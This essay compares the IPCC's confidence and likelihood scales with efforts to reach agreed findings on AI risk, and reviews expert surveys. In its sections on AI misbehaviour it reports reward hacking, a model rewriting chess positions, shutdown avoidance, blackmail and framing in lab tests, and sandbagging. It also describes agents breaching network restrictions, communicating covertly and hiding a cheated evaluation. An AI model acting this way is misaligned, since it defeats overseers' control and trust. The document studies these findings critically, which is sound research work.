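The IPCC's first two reports had no common system for grading certainty. Richard Moss and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider wrote the first guidance in 2000, for the third report. They defined "high confidence" as a probability of 67% to 95%. Working Group I used its own likelihood scale, and Working Group III did not adopt the guidance. A new note for the fourth report, published in 2007, let each working group choose among several approaches and redefined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

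The Working Group II volume of that report stated, with no sound scientific basis, that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Media attention to errors in the report led to an independent review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. An IPCC (2026) paper on the panel's governing principles lists changes that followed, including new procedures for evaluating uncertainty and correcting errors.

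The review also criticised Working Group II for assigning high confidence to statements too vague to disprove easily. It recommended that all three groups rate the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts, as Working Group III already did, and add probabilities where appropriate. The 2010 note adopted this approach and removed the numbers from the confidence scale. It also warned authors against findings so general that they lose their meaning.

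The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its sixth assessment, but it is not yet clear whether the seventh will use different scales. The working groups' bureaus or the IPCC chair can issue new guidance without line-by-line approval, so the scales could change more easily than the rules for approving summaries.

### Whether the two scales fit together

Philosophers have found a puzzle in how the confidence and likelihood scales combine. The 2013 report stated with high confidence that the ECS was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and with medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6 °C. The first statement leaves a probability of at most about one-third for all values outside the range, so it implies with high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C was also at most about one-third. Yet the report gave only medium confidence for values that high.

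*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critical reply by a philosopher, explains Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill's solution, which attaches confidence to a probability rather than a range of temperatures. Scientists can then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is below 10% and high confidence that it is below one-third. The vaguer claim deserves more confidence because more of the evidence supports it.

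To apply this, authors would rank probability distributions by plausibility. Suppose the two most plausible ones give chances of nearly 0% and just under 10% that the ECS exceeds 6 °C. The authors would report "very unlikely" with medium confidence. If they then added three less plausible distributions, with chances of up to 25%, they would report "unlikely" with high confidence.

The reply argues that the IPCC could not do this sensibly. Most published distributions for the ECS use only part of the evidence, so authors could not rank them against each other as complete opinions. The 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues is one of the few attempts to combine all the evidence, and most climate variables have nothing comparable. Even with a complete set of distributions, nobody has a principled way to rank them by plausibility.

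These are strong objections to the sorting procedure, but they do not resolve the original puzzle. Authors could still state a narrow range with medium confidence and a wider one with high confidence, if they explained how they judged each. Other researchers have proposed dropping the confidence scale. That would be simpler, but readers could no longer tell a probability based on decades of research from one based on very little.

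### How authors and readers interpret the words

IPCC authors differ in how they use the scales. Some treat "very high confidence" and "very likely" as nearly interchangeable and choose between them based on whether they have numbers. Others use likelihood for the result of a statistical analysis and confidence for their own view of whether to trust it.

In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed authors from several disciplines. Physical scientists knew the 2010 guidance better than the others and followed it more often. Respondents' confidence depended more on the strength of the evidence than on agreement. They also assigned wider probability ranges to likelihood terms paired with "medium confidence" than to those paired with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the official definitions.

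The IPCC's main safeguard is the "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence and agreement behind a finding. A reader who doubts a rating can look up the reasons for it. Traceable accounts do not make ratings from different chapters comparable, but the summary presents them side by side as if they were.

The public misreads the likelihood terms more seriously. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from the 2007 report conveyed. The answers were generally too close to 50%, even among people who could consult the IPCC's definitions. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70%, for example, thinks the opposite outcome has a 30% chance, when the IPCC means at most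 10%.

Both studies also tested printing the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and this brought people's answers closer to the official meanings. In its own guidance, the IPCC prefers a numerical range where there is enough information, yet it still defined the likelihood terms in a footnote in its 2021 summary. An AI panel could easily avoid this mistake by printing the numbers beside the terms.

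### Whether consensus hides the extremes

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, across its range of emissions scenarios. These figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the models of the time could not simulate it well. The report disclosed the omission and added that faster ice flow could raise the upper figures by 10 to 20 cm, or possibly more, but many readers would have remembered only the range.

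Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist and IPCC author, and three colleagues criticised this approach in *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in the journal *Science*. They accepted that consensus had been valuable when governments still needed convincing that there was a problem. But they argued that by 2007 governments had more need of a full account of the uncertainty, including outcomes that models could not capture. For example, a sea wall designed for the middle of a range may be too low.

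In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and colleagues found that the IPCC's physical scientists had underestimated some important changes and overestimated less often. They suggested that scientists value restraint so highly that they require stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

The ice-sheet case supports this argument, but not every projection has been too cautious. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked. The planet has warmed more slowly, partly because greenhouse gases increased less than that scenario assumed. The claim about Himalayan glaciers was far too alarming. Brysse and colleagues chose cases in which they suspected excessive caution, so their study cannot show how common such caution is.

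The IPCC has partly accepted the criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. They warned that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that earlier estimates can influence later ones too much. They therefore suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the group discussion.

By 2021 the IPCC had changed how it reported sea level rise. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists did not understand the ice sheets well enough. Using separate scales for likelihood and confidence let the IPCC warn about a dangerous outcome without claiming to know its probability. The IPCC (2026) outline for Working Group I's contribution to the seventh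 report includes a chapter on abrupt changes and low-likelihood, high-impact events.

Authors still face pressure to be cautious. According to *Uncertainty*, they sometimes leave contentious findings out of the draft summary because they expect governments to challenge them. Low-confidence findings are easy to challenge, since a delegate can ask why the summary should mention something so doubtful. The omitted findings usually remain in the chapters, which far fewer people read.

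### What the procedure added to the science

The evidence that people have warmed the planet did not come from the IPCC's procedure, and governments could not have reached that finding by negotiation if the evidence had been poor.

The procedure gave scientists a way to publish their disagreements without appearing to know nothing. In 2013, they gave a likely range for the ECS and explained in a footnote why they had no best estimate. Because "likely" had a fixed meaning, the range was also open to criticism, and Zickfeld and colleagues could compare it with the probabilities that individual scientists gave.

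Government approval gave the findings political weight. Governments do not usually question an approved summary in the UN climate negotiations, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). At the 2023 conference in Dubai, for example, they adopted the IPCC's finding that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, relative to 2019.

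Approval has no legal force, and governments can back away from it. After governments approved a 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States formally stated that it did not endorse all of the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. They objected to how others might use it to call for stronger action. But they had already approved its summary line by line, which made the science harder to dispute.

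AI experts could adopt the two scales without involving governments. They would then have a common way to state what they agree on and how sure they are, but no government would have committed itself to the wording. Line-by-line approval could add that commitment, though it would also slow the reports and let governments delete findings they dislike.

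## Which findings about AI risk could form an agreed core

Before experts on AI risk can grade their findings on the IPCC's scales, they need findings that nearly all of them accept. Four statements are plausible candidates:

- The capabilities of AI models are rising quickly.
- AI already aids fraud and cyberattacks.
- Models trained by current methods sometimes break instructions or pursue unintended ends.
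- No known method guarantees that they will not.

Two international assessments published in 2026 support all four findings: the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, and the July preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other scientists contributed to both, so agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

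### Capabilities are rising quickly

Researchers measure capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. The UN panel compiled the best results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier score | Score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Science at PhD level | 36% in 2023 | about 95% |
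| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws in real software | 22.6% a year earlier | 83.1% |

These scores may exaggerate the progress. A model can do well on a benchmark because the answers were in its training data, so testers increasingly keep their questions private. But memorised answers cannot explain the gold-medal results that several AI systems achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

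A more important doubt is whether benchmarks represent the work people do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Yet even these three, who are among the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

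The linguist Emily Bender would object to the statement itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess and generate text have little in common, so it makes little sense to speak of their capabilities rising together. Experts could partly answer this objection by naming the systems and tasks. For example, they could say that general-purpose models have improved quickly at mathematics, programming and other work that people can check.

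That wording also leaves out future progress. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Experts can agree that AI has improved without agreeing on which of these will happen, much as climate scientists agree on past warming but disagree on climate sensitivity.

### AI already aids fraud and cyberattacks

Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented. They also report growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks, including some by groups associated with governments. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' analyses of how people misuse their products. The companies can see activity that outsiders can't, but they choose what to publish.

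Other evidence shows that the models have the necessary skills, which makes the companies' reports more believable. According to the UN panel, advanced models tested in spring 2026 found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the section of FFmpeg code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With help from advanced models, they fixed 423 in April 2026.

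The Firefox figures also show why it is hard to go further, because defenders use the same skill to repair software that attackers use to break into it. Greater capability therefore does not necessarily mean more successful attacks. To attribute a rise in fraud or hacking to AI, researchers would need to know how much crime there would have been without AI. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email might have written it anyway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of harm from AI-generated content are limited.

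Few experts on either side of the wider debate deny that criminals use AI, so the agreed core could now include that statement, but not one about how much crime AI has added.

### Models sometimes break instructions or pursue unintended ends

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for results that score well. The scoring is never perfect, so a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to interfere with the tests instead of writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

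Models also cheat outside training. In one study, models played chess against a much stronger program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games. The UN panel reports that models in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also reports accumulating evidence that AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, break instructions.

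Of the four candidates, this one is closest to the attribution of global warming. In both cases, researchers observe an effect that has several possible causes. An AI model may have learned the behaviour in training, the researchers may have prompted it, or it may be a random error. Climate scientists have only one planet, so they use simulations to separate the causes of warming. AI researchers can experiment on the model itself by training copies of it differently and comparing them.

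### Two experiments on what models learn in training

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), researchers further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the retrained model about subjects unrelated to programming.

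According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, compared with 0% for the original model. In some answers the model proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and in others it gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained one copy of the model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither copy showed the same effect. The secure code rules out the extra training itself as the cause, and the educational examples rule out insecure code by itself. The remaining difference is that the misaligned model had learned to give flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

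Other researchers have repeated the experiment with mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that GPT-4o became worse on all six benchmarks, with deception rising by 23 percentage points. Results varied across openly available models, and the paper cites another team that found no effect in one of them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared secure and insecure training in four model families, using 240 answers from each version of a model, and found that alignment fell after insecure training in all four. The effect is therefore real, but its size depends on the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that it also depends on the training examples.

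Reward hacking is more relevant to ordinary training because it can happen by accident, whereas no developer would deliberately train a commercial model to write insecure code. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking in Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still earn the reward by cheating, such as by ending the program before the tests ran, and its instructions contained hints about how to do so. For comparison, they trained other copies on a version of the problems without the loopholes, with five copies in each condition because chance affects what a model learns.

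They then measured misalignment with three tests. In the first, an automated auditor put each model through a range of conversations based on 101 scenarios. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it from being introduced. In the third, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for an offence. Another AI model judged the responses.

Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, and by the end of training those models cheated nearly every time. Misalignment did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. If the researchers had only compared models that happened to cheat with models that didn't, some other difference could have caused both the cheating and the misalignment. They addressed this problem by choosing which copies would train on the version without loopholes.

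Jose and Stastny also trained some copies with an instruction that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. These copies still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on alignment as copies that never learned to. As with the educational code, the effect of the bad behaviour on alignment depended on its context.

The experiment confirmed earlier work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had found both the misalignment and the benefit of the instruction. Another team found no measurable benefit in the models it tested, so the evidence that the instruction helps is mixed.

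Together, the two experiments are good evidence that training can cause broad misalignment, but they do not show how often ordinary commercial training does so. Researchers also lack an accepted explanation of the mechanism, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that many aspects remain unresolved. *Follow the Gradient* describes one proposal, that training settles on a general tendency to misbehave because this is a more stable solution than misbehaving only in code. Climate scientists, by contrast, had a theory of greenhouse warming long before anyone detected the warming.

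### Role-play, contrived tests and anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by 12 researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the best-known criticism of research on misbehaving models. It compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were impressed by isolated successes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

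Summerfield and colleagues think some AI researchers have also relied too much on anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also object to studies without proper controls. In one experiment on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that the model can follow instructions, which is little cause for alarm.

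Many tests also use artificial scenarios. In a well-known study, a model blackmailed an employee after learning of his affair, but the researchers had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly on stage but may be honest at home.

These criticisms are strong against the claims they address, which are mostly about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They are weaker against the claim that models sometimes break instructions. Summerfield and colleagues refer to a large literature on how badly specified rewards lead to unwanted behaviour, and they accept that the chess result for o3 was warranted. They do not dismiss the possibility of scheming or even existential risk, and they want better experiments because they take the risks seriously.

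The two training experiments provide some of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. In July 2025, they could find no formal peer review of the main studies they discussed. In January 2026, *Nature* published the work of Betley and colleagues after peer review. Both experiments also compared the trained models with controls. Jose and Stastny's scenarios were just as artificial as the earlier ones, but every model faced the same scenarios, so role-play alone would not explain why the models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than the others. Training may have changed which role a model tends to play, but that would still be an effect of training.

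Role-play is also a less reassuring explanation when a model can act on real computers, because an agent that deletes a company's files does the same damage whether or not it was imitating a character from its training data.

The dispute over scheming affects how an agreed core could be worded. Critics can accept that models sometimes act against their instructions, because anyone can check what a model did, but many will not accept that models have goals of their own or intend to deceive. The phrase "pursue unintended ends" is close to a claim about goals, so experts would have to define it by observable behaviour, such as repeatedly taking steps towards a result that the user had ruled out.

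### One breach with two explanations

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around their network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps, according to the UN panel's September brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

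This was not a fictional scenario, so one of the main objections to laboratory tests does not apply. However, the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives two plausible explanations for it. The more obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more worrying one, in the panel's view, is that current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may break safety rules they have recognised and hide what they have done.

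Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accept only the first explanation. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because agents will take harmful shortcuts if a developer gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They also reject the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in its context. They would hold the company liable and worry that talk of misalignment shifts the blame to the model.

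Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reach a similar conclusion through philosophical argument. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story from its context but can't assess whether the story makes sense. On this view, the breach exposed a limit of the agents' intelligence. Archer and Suhendra still think such systems pose risks.

The critics are right that the breach can be explained without attributing humanlike motives to the agents. But their own account supports much of the statement they seem to reject, because agents that take harmful shortcuts towards a fixed goal are pursuing it in ways their developer did not intend. Many researchers would call that misalignment.

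The two explanations are also compatible, whereas the Sun and carbon dioxide cannot both have caused most of the recent warming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents try to break out of a test in 10% of runs and the security measures fail to stop 20% of those attempts. A breach then happens in 2% of runs. Either perfect security or agents that never tried to break out would have prevented every breach, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the breaches is due to each cause. Climate scientists can divide up the warming because the effects of its different causes roughly add together, but the breach rate comes from multiplying the two rates.

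Researchers can still study the causes separately. They could place differently trained agents behind the same security measures, or the same agents behind different measures, and count how often the agents attempt a breach and how often they succeed. Those rates can't be estimated from a single incident, and the outcome also depends on how capable the agents are. In his summary, Bengio lists three conditions that combined in the breach: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

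Experts could agree that the breach was a confirmed case of agents acting against restrictions, and that both neglected security and training contributed to it. They could not use it to support a particular probability of catastrophe. The UN panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and warns that stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones.

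### No known method guarantees that models will behave

The UN panel states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. A single method that provided such a guarantee would refute this statement, but nobody can prove directly that no such method exists. The best evidence for the statement is therefore the record of remedies that seemed to work and then failed.

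*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether mixing harmless examples in with the insecure code prevents emergent misalignment. It appeared to when the models were asked ordinary questions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and its successor GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when an added instruction placed the models in a coding context, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure examples, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have missed most of this misalignment.

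Jose and Stastny had a similar result with another remedy. Before the reward-hacking training, they trained some copies of the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. When questioned, these copies gave answers that favoured reward hacking, even under challenge, so the document training seemed to have worked. After they learned to reward hack, however, they became more misaligned than copies trained without the documents. The four copies with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four copies out of nine, so if the documents made no difference, the chance of those four copies having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

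Testing cannot supply the missing evidence, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

A fair objection is that no technology comes with a guarantee, so the statement is true partly because it sets such a high standard. People fly even though aircraft sometimes crash. But aviation authorities can estimate how often aircraft fail from long experience with similar machines, while AI developers release new models every few months and have few reliable ways to predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. The UN panel describes verifying that agents will behave as intended and remain controllable as an unsolved problem. Experts could make the statement more informative by adding that nobody can yet put a reliable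 upper limit on the failure rate of advanced agents, although that claim would need its own assessment.

There is little sign that experts dispute the lack of a guarantee, but they disagree on how to respond. Tucker and colleagues favour legal liability, many safety researchers want better training methods, and others would limit what agents can access. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to the layered safeguards in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which do not depend on any single part working perfectly. She adds that such safeguards may not be enough for more capable agents.

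### Where sceptics of catastrophe join the core and where they leave it

An agreed core would be of limited use if only worried researchers accepted it, so the sceptics' views matter. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belonged to the writing group of the 2026 safety report, and Arvind Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The report includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views, so their own writing is better evidence of whether they accept its findings than their participation is.

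In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described advanced AI as a transformative technology. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to test for it. They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is one. None of this conflicts with the four candidates, and the first candidate is close to what they write.

They disagree with more worried experts about what happens after a model becomes capable. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' capabilities will. An AI-designed drug, for example, must still go through clinical trials. They reject the assumption that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would easily overcome such obstacles. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they emphasise society's resilience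 more than restricting access or perfecting alignment.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained why they found it hard to identify a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. Experts would therefore do better to state the findings that both sides accept, and list the later steps in the argument on which the two sides differ, than to average the two views.

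Among other critics, Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence", Tucker and colleagues object to placing responsibility on the model, and Archer and Suhendra object to the idea that a language model could go rogue at all. Careful wording can accommodate much of this, because critics can hold any of these objections without denying what the models have done.

The table rates the four candidates using the IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above, because no one has surveyed a representative group of experts on these exact statements.

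| Candidate, worded for the core | Strength of evidence | Breadth of agreement | Main remaining dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models have improved quickly on tasks with checkable answers | Robust | High | Whether open-ended work is improving as fast, and how long the trend will last |
| AI already aids fraud and cyberattacks | Robust that it happens, limited on how much harm it adds | High | How much of the harm would have happened without AI, and whether attackers or defenders gain more |
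| Models trained by current methods sometimes act against instructions or towards results that nobody intended | Robust for the behaviour, medium for training as its cause | High for the behaviour, medium for calling it misalignment | How often it happens in ordinary use, and whether it involves anything like goals |
| No known method guarantees that models will not do so | Medium, from remedies that failed or only partly worked | High | How much a guarantee matters if other safeguards are in place |

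## How far AI experts' risk estimates differ, and whether they share a quantity to estimate

Experts who agree that AI models sometimes break instructions can still disagree enormously about where that might lead. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Turing Award winner Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. An existential catastrophe is usually taken to mean human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Researchers have put similar questions to larger groups, because two extreme estimates reveal little about what other experts think.

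### What researchers asked and what experts answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have affected the numbers.

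Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they did not give the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, the experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that the world takes practical, cost-effective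 precautions.

Without new precautions, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons, and both fell to 12% with precautions. The estimate for misalignment was about 17% without precautions and 9% with them.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up these results as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. The experts were answering a broader question. The Delphi study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy, so an expert could give 20% without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues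 first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

Readers can't combine the 24 figures into one probability because the risks overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but this calculation doesn't hold for overlapping risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one.

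Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, which describes the uncertainty of the average, not the range of opinion. If 50 experts said 2% and another 50 said 41%, the average would be 21.5%, with an interval of about 18% to 25%, even though nobody gave an estimate close to it. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

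The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%.

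The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Much of the apparent disagreement between published estimates therefore comes from questions that use different harm thresholds and dates.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some of the disagreement is real. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published the results as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). All the participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

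The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the worried participants 31. The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their median estimates still differed by a factor of about 170.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

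| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | Median of 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters, 2023 | The same | Median of 0.12% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | Average of 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
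| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100 | Median of 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |

### Why the gap looks so much wider than for climate sensitivity

AI experts' risk estimates differ by a factor of 170, while the top of the IPCC's very likely range for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is only 2.5 times the bottom. Comparing the two ratios is unfair because ECS is a quantity and the AI figures are probabilities of an extreme outcome.

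Suppose two climate scientists have best estimates of 2.5 and 4 °C for the ECS, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.75 °C. The first gives a 0.04% chance that the ECS is above 5 °C, and the second gives 9%. These probabilities differ by a factor of more than 200, although the best estimates are only 1.5 °C apart. If they published only the chance of an ECS above 5 °C, they would look as divided as the AI experts.

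The climate scientists can compare their full distributions for equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), find the 1.5 °C difference, and trace it to their estimates of cloud effects or past aerosol cooling. ECS has a true value regardless of what anyone believes, so each new measurement can bring their estimates closer together.

AI experts have no equivalent of global temperature. Their probability of catastrophe combines judgments about many things, and no instrument can measure it. Even the outcome would do little to show whose estimate was right, since estimates of 1% and 20% are both compatible with a catastrophe happening or not happening.

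### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Breaking the judgment into steps can show where people disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He set out six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In the table, an invented, more sceptical expert halves four of his figures.

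| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, act and understand their situation at an advanced level | 65% | 32.5% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 32.5% |
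| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.32% |

Carlsmith's total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The two experts differ by a factor of two on each of four premises, so their totals differ by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. A factor of about 2.3 on each of the six premises would be enough to produce the 170-fold gap in the adversarial collaboration.

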